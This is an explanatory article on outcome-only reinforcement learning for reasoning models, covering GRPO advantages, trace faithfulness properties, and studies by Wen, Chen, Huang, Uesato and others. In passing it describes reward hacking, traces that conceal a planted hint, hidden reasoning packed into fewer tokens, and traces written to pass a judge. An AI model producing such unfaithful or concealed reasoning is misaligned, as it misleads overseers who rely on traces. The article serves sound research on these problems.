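# Reasoning traces that come apart from the final answer when only the answer is rewarded

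## How a model is trained to reason when only its answer is scored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers train models to do this largely through reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts at a task, a program scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The program usually scores only the final answer, not the trace, and does so by comparing that answer with a stored correct answer, called the reference answer.

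People nonetheless read traces as an account of how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, point out that this reading assumes both that the model used the trace to reach the answer and that an outside reader could reach the same answer from the trace. Rewarding only the answer does not test either assumption, and on many tasks Yu and colleagues found answers that hardly depended on the trace.

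*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training a model after its initial training on internet text, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier recipes scored responses with a reward model, a network that learns to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise.

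To score an answer, a program must be able to find it in the response. The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied a widely used template for this in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and to write mathematical results in a box. Software then splits the response at the tags and keeps only the answer.

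### Matching the answer to the reference

Exact match is the simplest test. The reward function in *DeepVideo-R1* (2025), a video-understanding project, extracts the text between the answer tags and returns 1 if it equals the reference and 0 otherwise. This works for option letters and whole numbers, but it fails when a correct answer can be written in several ways, since 1/2, 0.5 and 50% are different strings.

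Rule-based checkers avoid some of these problems by parsing the answer first. A mathematics checker compares expressions, and a coding checker runs the model's program against prepared test cases. The puzzle collection ReasoningGym, on which Yu and colleagues trained their models, has a separate function for each task that returns a score between 0 and 1. These checkers still make mistakes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) lists correct answers on which three mathematics checkers gave different results. One rejected a boxed f(x) = 2x even though the reference answer was also f(x) = 2x. Two rejected a correct set of ten integers when the model split it between two boxes. In training, rejecting a correct answer has the same effect as the model giving a wrong one.

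When the answer is a region of an image, near misses are common, and a yes-or-no test doesn't measure how close the answer was. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. Suppose the true box is 10 units square and the model's box is the same size but 5 units too far to the right. They share 50 square units and cover 150, so the IoU is one third. *UniVG-R1* (2025) uses the IoU itself as the reward, which here would be 0.33. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to find elements of a computer screen, gives a reward of 1 for an IoU above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the same box would get 0. DeepVideo-R1 applies the same ratio to stretches of time in a video.

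Many fields have no automatic checker. A correct answer in history or biology may be worded in many ways, so a second language model acts as judge. For *General-Reasoner* (2025), researchers trained a fairly small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to decide whether a student answer is equivalent to the reference answer, given the question. It writes some reasoning and ends with true or false. General-purpose models can do the same job when prompted. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) treats a strong judge as most important where answers are hard to verify. Equivalence can also depend on what the question asks for. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which could count as equal in an estimate but not in a question about exact values.

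A judge of this kind scores only the answer, but it may still see the reasoning. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) defines the correctness label as a function of the question, the whole response and the reference. A fixed rule extracts the answer from the response and ignores the rest, but a persuasive trace could sway a language model that reads the whole response. Extracting the answer first and giving the judge only that removes the risk.

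### The reward formula

Most recipes add a term for format. Write z for the trace, a for the answer and g for the reference answer. The reward is then

R(z, a) = M(a, g) + λ · F

where M is the match score from one of the methods above, F is 1 if the response has its tags in the right places and 0 if it does not, and λ sets the weight of the format term. The weight is often small. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) uses 0.1, against an IoU of at most 1. Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, pays 2 for a correct answer and 0.5 for format. DeepSeek-AI gave the two terms equal weight.

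The trace z appears on the left side of the formula but not on the right, and F checks the tags around the trace but not the text between them. GuirlVG's format check, for example, is a text pattern that matches an opening reasoning tag, any run of characters, a closing reasoning tag, optional white space, and then an answer tagged in the same way. The run of characters can have length zero, so an empty trace passes, as does a trace about a different question. R therefore stays the same if the trace is replaced but the answer and tags are kept.

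DeepSeek-AI chose not to score the trace. It trained its first model of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning without first using the customary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. The team suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It also avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks, for both outcomes and steps, because it had observed that they invite reward hacking, where training finds responses that score well without being good. Beliaev gives a more basic reason for leaving the trace unscored, which is that nobody has labels for good thinking that would show which step was the insight and which was filler.

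Some recipes do include the trace in the reward. In training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI added a term equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language, and scored the reasoning as well as the reply for safety. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.2 to the reward for a correct response whose length falls within a set range. A trace can satisfy all of these terms without supporting its answer. Some rewards check the steps themselves, but they depart from the usual recipe. For example, *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests traces of running code block by block.

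### From reward to update: four rollouts

A learning algorithm uses the rewards to update the model. Studies in this literature usually use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of proximal policy optimization that needs less computation. That older method trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average score of several attempts at the same question as its baseline.

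In each training step, the model answers each question several times. Each attempt, including both the trace and the answer, is called a rollout. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts per question for R1-Zero and used 32 questions per step. The program scores each rollout, subtracts the mean score of the rollouts for that question, and divides by their standard deviation. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives the result, called the advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. To limit the change, a clipping rule removes the gain from moving a token's probability beyond a set ratio to its old value, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model, which is an earlier copy of the model.

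Suppose a model must work out how many minutes a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:15. The reference answer is 145. The model produces four rollouts, all with their tags in order.

| Rollout | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 14:50 to 17:00 is 130 minutes, and 15 more makes 145 | 145 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Contradictory | 14:50 to 17:15 is 2 hours 15 minutes, which makes 135 | 145 | 1 | +0.58 |
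| Empty | (no text) | 145 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Slip | 14:50 to 17:00 is 130 minutes, and 15 more makes 145 | 154 | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75, so three rollouts lie 0.25 above it and one lies 0.75 below. The average squared deviation is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing each rollout's deviation by 0.433 gives +0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the one. The formula in DeepSeekMath doesn't specify which standard deviation to use. The sample version, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, gives +0.5 and −1.5. The format term has no effect here because it adds the same amount to all four rewards, and subtracting the mean removes it.

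The contradictory trace gets the same advantage as the sound one, so the update also makes its faulty subtraction more likely. The update pushes hardest against the rollout that did all its arithmetic correctly and then swapped two digits, even though its trace is word for word the same as the sound rollout's. The steps from 130 to 145 therefore get +0.58 from one rollout and −1.73 from the other, a net of −1.15, while the steps that lead to 135 get +0.58. A single group has little effect, but a training run goes through thousands of them, and over the run a way of reasoning becomes more or less likely according to how often it ends in a correct answer.

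Beliaev states that, in general, two responses with the same answer receive the same advantage, however the model reasoned. Huang and colleagues argue that when a sound trace ends in a wrong answer, the negative advantage suppresses good reasoning and favours shorter, hedged traces. They also argue that the positive advantage for a right answer reached through a bad trace strengthens whatever shortcut produced the answer, such as a preference for a particular option letter. They infer both effects from the update rule and did not isolate either one.

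The empty trace may even be reinforced more strongly than the sound one, because DeepSeekMath's objective divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens. If the sound rollout has 200 tokens and the empty one has 10, each token of the sound rollout has a weight of 0.0029 and each token of the empty one has a weight of 0.058, twenty times as much. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a bias in GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that correct responses gain more per token when they are short, and wrong ones lose less per token when they are long.

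Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a second bias, since it gives some questions more weight than others. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as a one-line change, drops that division and corrects the treatment of length. The advantages in the example become +0.25 and −0.75, but the contradictory trace still gains as much as the sound one, because rescaling cannot separate two rollouts that have the same reward.

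When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their correctness scores are equal. Beliaev drops a group whose rewards are all equal, but a format term alone can make the rewards differ. *EFRame* (2025) warns that in groups with uniform correctness, the auxiliary terms dominate the advantage. Suppose all four answers are wrong, one rollout has broken tags, and the format weight is only 0.1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Dividing their deviations from the mean by their very small standard deviation gives +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, the same figures as before, so three wrong answers get full reinforcement for correct tags.

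### Five properties of a trace

The traces in the contradictory rollout and the empty one both fail to support their answers, but in different ways. Studies of "unfaithful" or "decoupled" reasoning mix at least five separate properties. The table defines each property and gives an invented trace that lacks only that one, where such a trace can exist.

| Property | Definition | Invented case that lacks only this |
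|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The trace points to the same answer as the one given. | Impossible. A trace that points elsewhere does not let a reader recover the given answer, so it lacks sufficiency too. The contradictory rollout above lacks both. |
| Causal use | The model's answer depends on the trace, so that changing the trace can change the answer. | A set of multiplications, mostly too hard for the model without working, includes 25 × 4. The trace gives 100 as a familiar product and confirms it by adding 25 four times. Any change to the trace still leaves the answer at 100. |
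| Sufficiency | Someone who sees only the trace could recover the answer. | For 17 × 24 − 8 the trace reads "multiply first, then subtract the last number", and the answer is 400. Changing "subtract" to "add" turns the answer into 416, but the trace by itself contains no numbers. |
| Disclosure | The trace mentions the factors, such as a planted hint, that changed the answer. | The prompt includes a remark that a professor favours option C. Without the remark the model picks B. With it, the trace makes a full case for C and omits the professor. |
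| Need | The model cannot reach the same accuracy on the task without writing reasoning. | The trace adds 348 and 275 column by column, and altering a carried digit alters the total. Asked for such totals at once, the model is right just as often. |

Need is a property of a model on a whole task, while the other four are properties of a single response. A model can therefore need written working for the set as a whole but not for an item like 25 × 4. If no trace in the set influenced its answer, removing the traces would not lower accuracy, so there would be neither causal use nor need. Disclosure holds by default when no outside factor changed the answer. Consistency and sufficiency differ in whether the reader has the question. A reader who has it can follow "multiply first, then subtract the last number" to 400, but a reader who has only those words cannot.

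Yu and colleagues express causal use and sufficiency in terms of probability. A model makes no causal use of its trace when, for a given question, its answer is statistically independent of the trace. The trace is sufficient when, for a given trace, the answer is independent of the question. They also describe mixed cases, in which a model could write detailed reasoning that anyone can check but that does not affect its answer, or could rely heavily on steps too vague for an outsider to follow.

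The train example also shows that these properties are only loosely related to reward. The contradictory rollout and the slip are both inconsistent, but one gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. None of the five properties requires the reasoning to be correct, so a rollout that gives the journey as 135 minutes in both its trace and its answer may have all five and still get a reward of 0.

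## Whether rewarding answers also selects for sound reasoning

Outcome-only training gives a sound trace and a contradictory one the same reward if both end in the right answer. But sound traces may reach the right answer more often, in which case training would favour them without ever scoring the reasoning. Some researchers argue that this indirect pressure is weak or absent, while others argue that it is what makes RLVR work. Both sides can use the same formula for expected reward, but they disagree about the values in it.

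A trace is sound here if its steps are correct and lead logically to the answer. A sound trace may still have no effect on the model's final answer.

### How the reward reaches the trace

Write x for the question, and keep z for the trace and g for the reference answer. The model writes z with probability π(z | x) and then gives an answer, whose probability may depend on both x and z. Let v(z) be the probability that this answer is g. If only one answer is correct and the checker uses exact match, a rollout earns 1 with probability v(z) and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore an average over traces:

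J = Σ π(z | x) · v(z)

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses this rewriting to train without an answer checker, by computing the probability of the reference answer directly.

Training moves the model's weights in the direction that raises J. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = Σ π(z | x) · v(z) · ∇log π(z | x) + Σ π(z | x) · ∇v(z)

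The left-hand sum, the trace term, raises the probability of each trace in proportion to how often that trace leads to g. The right-hand sum, the answer term, makes g more likely after whatever trace the model has written. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* writes the same gradient more compactly, treating the whole response as a single action and multiplying the gradient of its log-probability by the reward.

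Now suppose the model makes no causal use of its trace, so v(z) has the same value v for every trace. The trace term becomes v · Σ π(z | x) · ∇log π(z | x). Since π · ∇log π equals ∇π, the sum is the gradient of Σ π(z | x), the total probability of all traces. That total is always 1, so its gradient and the trace term are both 0.

For the same reason, subtracting a constant from v(z) leaves the trace term unchanged. Subtracting J gives

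trace term = Σ π(z | x) · (v(z) − J) · ∇log π(z | x)

When training rewards only the final answer, it favours a trace only if that trace leads to the reference answer more often than the model's average trace for the same question. GRPO estimates this difference by sampling a group of traces for the question and subtracting the group's mean reward from each trace's reward.

The trace term is zero only on average over many groups. In any one group, some traces happen to come before a right answer and get a positive advantage. Updates to the answer tokens can also change the traces, because the same weights produce both, and GRPO's drift penalty pulls traces back towards those of the reference model. But when v(z) is constant, the reward itself exerts no steady pressure to keep a trace sound, or to keep it at all.

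### Text that survives without helping

Useless text can persist in reasoning traces if the reward does not select against it. The forum essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that many patterns in traces are left over from earlier in training, like vestigial organs. Its main example is a model trained to approve or reject loan applications under a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Early in training, some responses approve a Canadian by chance, and the update reinforces their traces even if they never mention nationality. Meanwhile, the model learns the rule and can apply it either by writing it down or directly while producing the answer. Once both ways work equally well, writing the rule down earns no extra reward, so the mix of traces stays as it was.

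The essay predicted that a fully trained model would no longer need its trace. Andy Arditi, whose team had trained the loan model, tested this by forcing the response to begin with the recommendation. The model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time with a trace. Without one, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original prompt, which asks for reasoning, and 81.3% under a prompt that asks only for a recommendation. The essay takes this as confirmation and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That reading is generous, because the drop could also come from the missing reasoning, and the test can't separate the two. If guessing would be right half the time, the model kept only 48% to 63% of its margin over guessing.

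For a given question, the gradient does not, on average, reinforce text that never affects the answer. Useless text can still spread if it shares a trace with useful text, since both then get the same advantage, or if it once affected the answer. The loan experiments suggest the latter. When the hidden rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, the untrained model's comments on income led it to the right decision, and training tended to make them more common. Under the reversed rule, the same comments led it to the wrong decision, so training favoured traces that ignored or played down income and focused on something else, such as a master's degree. Those traces helped at first by steering the model away from the obvious decision. They were no longer useful once the model had learned the reversed rule, but the reward did nothing to remove them.

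One commenter on the essay doubted that much vestigial text would remain if training used a length penalty, familiar inputs and a purely outcome-based reward. The essay's author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, and expected the loan model to end up writing nothing, but advised against the penalty because it would reward a model for packing hidden reasoning into fewer tokens.

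### When a shortcut is easier to learn

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, argue that outcome reward actively favours shortcuts. They divide the content of a question into a reasoning feature C (the logical structure that determines the answer), a shortcut feature S (such as a word or sentence length that happens to go with certain answers in the training data) and noise. Their theorem has two assumptions:

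- On the training questions, S predicts the reward so well that C adds nothing once S is known. In symbols, R ⊥ C | S, where R is the reward.
- S is much easier to learn than C, meaning that the model needs far fewer examples to learn it.

Under these assumptions, a model can earn nearly the full reward with an internal representation that encodes only S, and training tends to produce that representation because it is easier to reach.

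Much of this conclusion is built into the assumptions. A representation that depends only on S cannot carry information about C beyond what S contains, however the model learned it. The substantive claim is that training favours the easier solution. Chen and colleagues support it by appealing to the known bias of gradient descent towards simple functions. They also describe training as a trade-off between predicting the reward and compressing the input, but call this a conceptual surrogate for the actual training loss.

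A second result gives a minimum expected loss on new kinds of question, but only for a model that has already settled on the shortcut. Let η be the share of all kinds of reasoning problem on which the shortcut still works, and let δ be a lower bound on the average loss on the rest. The expected loss is then at least (1 − η) · δ. If η is 0.8 and δ is 0.5, the loss is at least 0.1, no matter how many more training questions of the same kinds the developer adds.

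To test the theory, Chen and colleagues took 472 problems from the MATH benchmark and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with outcome supervision solved 79.2% of the original problems but only 43.6% of the rewritten ones. When trained with process supervision, which scores each step, the same model solved 81.1% of the originals and 73.4% of the rewritten ones. Outcome-trained models often restated the new rule in the trace and then calculated by the old one.

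The shortcut in this experiment is a habit from pre-training. The comparison has no results for the models before either kind of supervision, so it cannot show that outcome reward created or strengthened the habit. It does show that process supervision overcame the habit far better than outcome supervision did. Chen and colleagues add that their effect may weaken where the shortcut is hard to learn or the reasoning is simple.

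### The argument that sound traces win

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, start from the opposite assumption. Let p be the probability that the model writes a sound trace for a question. Let α be the probability of a right answer after a sound trace, and β the probability after an unsound one. Their theorem has three premises:

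- α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues call this the logic prior, because they expect pre-training to have taught the model which conclusions follow from which steps.
- The rewards in a group differ, so their standard deviation σ is above 0.
- The group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be reliable.

The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting it from α and from β, and dividing by σ, gives the expected advantages:

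sound trace: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound trace: −p(α − β) / σ

Since α exceeds β, sound traces gain on average and unsound traces lose, so by the theorem p keeps rising. For example, if p is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.4, the mean reward is 0.55 and σ is 0.50. The average advantage is then about +0.70 for sound traces and −0.30 for unsound ones.

This is the trace term from the gradient, with the traces sorted into sound and unsound. α is the average of v(z) over sound traces, and β is the average over unsound ones. If v(z) is constant, α equals β and both advantages are 0. The logic prior therefore already assumes causal use, because for a fixed question, sound traces can do better only if the answer depends on the trace. The theorem describes how training builds on that dependence, but it cannot show that training creates it where it is missing.

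The proof also compares the average sound trace with the average unsound one, and some unsound traces may do better than the sound ones. Suppose that 30% of traces are sound and right 90% of the time, 10% use a shortcut that is right 98% of the time, and 60% are muddled and right 20% of the time. Unsound traces are right 31% of the time overall, so the logic prior holds. The average reward is 0.49, which sound traces beat by 0.41 and shortcut traces by 0.49. If training eliminates the muddled traces and leaves three sound traces for every shortcut, the average rises to 0.92. Sound traces are then 0.02 below average and shortcuts 0.06 above it. The logic prior no longer holds, because the only unsound traces left are right more often than the sound ones. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen during training as spurious correlations fade, but they do not prove it.

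The algebra doesn't depend on the meaning of "sound" either, so any feature that correlates with correct answers to the same question gets the same boost. In their 2025 preprint, Wen and colleagues replaced sound and unsound with long and short to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. They also acknowledge that the logic prior can fail, because a base model may carry biases or factual errors into traces that still end correctly. They suspect that training reinforced such traces in R1-Zero, causing its poor readability and mixing of languages.

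### Wrong reasoning behind right answers

Whether α exceeds β has to be measured, and relevant data existed before the term RLVR. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) studied grade-school word problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. In their most outcome-based recipe, they gave the model five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions per problem, kept those with the right final answer and fine-tuned the model on them. They compared this with SFT on human-written solutions. For each model, human raters then checked the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems for any wrong step.

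The two models gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for SFT. Among correctly answered problems, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's traces contained an error, against 11.4% for SFT. The raters often disagreed, so these rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8% when counting only errors that both raters marked, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% when counting errors that either marked. In one flawed trace, a model correctly calculated that a man uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to reach the right total for two days.

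Outcome training produced traces that were less sound than those from imitating human solutions, but this comparison can't establish that it made traces worse, because the study doesn't report trace error for the 70-billion-parameter model before training. When outcome training followed supervised fine-tuning, trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

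Another result from Uesato and colleagues supports the logic prior. They trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77%. Reinforcement learning against this reward model gave a trace error of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for training directly on final answers. In these problems, sound steps were evidently a good guide to the outcome. Uesato and colleagues warned that mathematics may be a favourable case, because wrong steps there seldom lead to the right number.

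Wen and colleagues studied harder mathematics and much longer training. They were responding to a finding by Yang Yue and colleagues in 2025 about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is right. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up and overtook them as K grew, which suggested that RLVR only makes existing abilities easier to sample. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base models' successes were lucky. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both the answer and the trace are correct. If D of G samples meet that standard, then

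CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of D. Suppose a model gives 10 samples, of which 4 have the right answer and 1 of those has a sound trace. Pass@3 is 0.83 and CoT-Pass@3 is 0.30.

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training on about 17,000 mathematical problems with DAPO, an open recipe in the style of GRPO. A smaller language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged every trace three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the catching-up effect appeared again under Pass@K, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on the 2025 competition, which came out after the base model's training data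 cutoff.

The advantage was smaller on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which includes physics problems and free-form answers. For a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, RLVR on mathematics produced no distinct gap at large K, even under CoT-Pass@K.

Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training to see when the improvement arises. Their run reached about 44% accuracy on a single attempt, below the original's reported figure of over 50%. Among right answers, the share with a sound trace rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts. After 400 steps, the model almost always gave the right answer to most of the training questions it had fully learned, but the median share of sound traces among those right answers was only about 0.7. Once every answer to a question is right, training that rewards only answers cannot correct the remaining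 flawed traces.

These results depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues calculate that requiring all three checks to pass cuts false approvals exponentially. That assumes independent errors, but one model judging the same trace three times may make the same mistake each time. They checked many cases by hand and call their reliance on a model judge a key limitation. They also say the improvement could mean that the trained model had learned to write traces in which this judge finds no error. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat gains in CoT-Pass@K as signals about behaviour, since a trace need not reflect the model's internal computation. They also warn that small changes in a judging setup can shift scores by as much as the gains papers report.

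Wen and colleagues also tested the traces without relying on the judge, by fine-tuning copies of the base model on traces from different stages of the run. Traces from later stages produced better models, and a copy fine-tuned on the final model's traces nearly matched that model's accuracy on a single attempt. Even among traces the judge had marked as flawed, later ones produced better models. The traces evidently improved in ways that a judge's verdict of sound or unsound only partly captures.

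### Questions that a model can guess

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess almost never succeeds. Blind guesses succeed more often on multiple-choice questions, so the theorem's premises hold less well there. The table assumes that 10% of traces are sound and that sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time. The other columns follow from β, the success rate of unsound traces.

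| Question | β | Expected advantage of a sound trace | Right answers that follow an unsound trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 0 to 999, blind guess | 0.001 | +2.81 | 1% |
| Four options, blind guess | 0.25 | +1.26 | 71% |
| Answer that the model knows without working | 0.9 | 0 | 90% |

With four options, the logic prior still holds, and sound traces gain on average. But most rewarded rollouts have unsound traces, and each gets a positive advantage in its own group. These gains cancel out only because similar traces fail elsewhere. If some unsound traces beat blind guessing, for example by exploiting a pattern in the wrong options, their gains will not cancel out.

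The assumption of a large group matters more here too. If 10% of traces are sound, 19% of groups of 16 rollouts, the size DeepSeek-AI used, contain no sound trace. In a group of 16 unsound traces, the chance of at least one right answer is 99% when there are four options and under 2% when the answer can be any whole number up to 999. So nearly every group without a sound trace reinforces a lucky guess on the multiple-choice question, but on the AIME question nearly every such group has identical rewards and provides no training signal.

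In the last row, the advantage of a sound trace is exactly 0, because the answer does not depend on the working. Rewards also stop differing as the model's success rate on a question nears 100%, so learning on that question stops and leaves the remaining traces as they are. In code, by contrast, Wen and colleagues regard lucky successes as much less likely, because a program has to pass its tests when it runs, so they use ordinary Pass@K.

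Later evidence from a wider range of tasks shows that the conditions for selection are often missing. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome reward on 40 ReasoningGym tasks and measured causal use and sufficiency, but not soundness, before and after training. Causal use fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17, and both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

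The model's traces tended to influence its answers on the same tasks before and after training (the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.40). The correlation for sufficiency was 0.62. This fits the gradient argument that reward can only amplify existing differences between traces. The correlations do not prove it, since some tasks may require more written working than others both before and after training.

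## Traces that contradict the answer given

When a trace points to one answer and the model gives another, a reader can see the mismatch without running experiments on the model. The train example contains two such mismatches. In the slip, correct reasoning ends in a wrong answer, and in the contradictory rollout, faulty reasoning ends in the right one. Rewarding only the answer discourages slips and encourages contradictory rollouts that end in the right answer.

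The answer term of the gradient helps correct the slip by making 145 more likely after working that ends in 145. The trace term makes sound working less likely only if slips are so common that sound working earns less reward than the average trace. Huang and colleagues' worry that outcome reward suppresses good reasoning therefore applies mainly to models that often fail to copy the trace's conclusion into the answer.

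After the contradictory rollout, the answer term makes 145 more likely after working that ends in 135. Updates like this over many questions teach the model to give the right answer regardless of what it has written. The success rate v(z) then becomes the same for every trace, and the trace term disappears. By this reasoning, training should make slips rarer, while contradictory right answers should stay as common or become more common.

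Consistency scores count both kinds of mismatch, as well as responses whose trace and answer give different wrong options. They miss false steps that still lead to the answer given, as in the mask calculation that Uesato and colleagues recorded.

### Multiple-choice questions about images and video

Huang and colleagues counted mismatches between reasoning and answer in the responses of Video-R1-7B, an open model trained on video questions with a variant of GRPO. On MMVU, a benchmark of specialist questions about videos, sound reasoning ended in a wrong answer in 18.4% of responses, and faulty reasoning ended in a right answer in 2.5%. The reward discourages the first kind of mismatch and favours the second, so selection alone would produce the opposite pattern. However, the figures describe only the finished model, and the first kind may have been even more common before training.

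The slip figure is surprisingly high. Video-R1-7B answers 62.9% of MMVU questions correctly, so the slip figure would mean that about half of its wrong answers followed sound reasoning. The model would have scored about 79% if it had always given the answer its trace supported.

Huang and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, which takes images, video and text. The Video-R1 team had already fine-tuned it on 165,000 worked examples, and Huang and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 9,200 questions about images and videos. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked each trace and answer as consistent or not. Human experts checked 50 responses from each of two benchmarks.

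In a separate test, the model saw the same video and question and its own earlier trace, but with the answer options shuffled. It then had to answer again. The score is the share of questions on which it picked the same option both times. The table also includes the model trained with the proposed remedy, Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning (ACRE).

| Test | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO | After SFT and ACRE |
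|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, MathVista (mathematics with images) | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Judge, MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Human experts, 50 from MathVista | 88% | 82% | 90% |
| Human experts, 50 from MMVU | 86% | 82% | 86% |
| Shuffled options, TempCompass (video) | 5.9% | 10.4% | 17.3% |
| Shuffled options, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Shuffled options, VideoMME (video) | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |

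GRPO lowered the share of responses the judge rated consistent by 3.9 percentage points on MathVista and 2.6 on MMVU. The human scores also fell, but by just three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU in a sample of 50. Most of the inconsistency existed before GRPO, since 15% to 18% of the SFT model's responses already failed the judge's test.

On shuffled options, GRPO did better than SFT on all three benchmarks. The two tests give different results because they treat option letters differently. Huang and colleagues observed that SFT traces often end with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)". If the model then answers C, the judge counts this as a perfect match. After the shuffle, C labels a different option, so a model that follows the letter in its trace changes its choice. Guessing among four options would reproduce the first choice a quarter of the time. The SFT model's 5.9% on TempCompass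 is far below that, which suggests that it followed the old letter to a new option.

A model can therefore get a low shuffling score because it follows its trace too literally, and it could score well by ignoring the trace and answering again from the video. The rise under GRPO fits either explanation: traces named letters less often, or the model depended less on its trace. Wording may also affect the judge's score, because a trace that ends by naming a letter is easy to check. If GRPO made such endings rarer, some of the fall in that score could come from harder judgements.

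Huang and colleagues conclude that post-training somehow causes models to lose the ability to retrieve the right answer from a sound trace. Neither comparison includes the model before SFT, so the figures show a difference between two kinds of post-training but not a loss of ability.

### Paying for answers that survive the shuffle

ACRE turns the shuffling test into a reward. During training, the model writes a trace and a first answer, and then answers again from the same trace with the options reordered. A bonus depends on both answers. With a correctness reward of 1, and leaving out the terms for format and length, the best setting that Huang and colleagues found gives these totals:

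| First answer | Answer after the shuffle | Correctness | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest change is for slips. Suppose a group has two fully successful rollouts, one slip whose trace gives the right answer after the shuffle, and one failure that repeats its wrong option. Under correctness alone, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Under ACRE, the rewards are 2, 2, 0.9 and 0.3, and the advantages become +0.96, +0.96, −0.55 and −1.37. The slip's penalty falls by about half, both for its sound trace and for its wrong final answer.

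When a right first answer becomes wrong after the shuffle, the reward drops by only 0.1. That difference is small in a group that mixes right and wrong first answers, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the first answers in a group are right and half of them fail after the shuffle, the advantage is −1 for those that fail and +1 for the rest. ACRE therefore penalizes fragile traces most on questions that the model already answers correctly.

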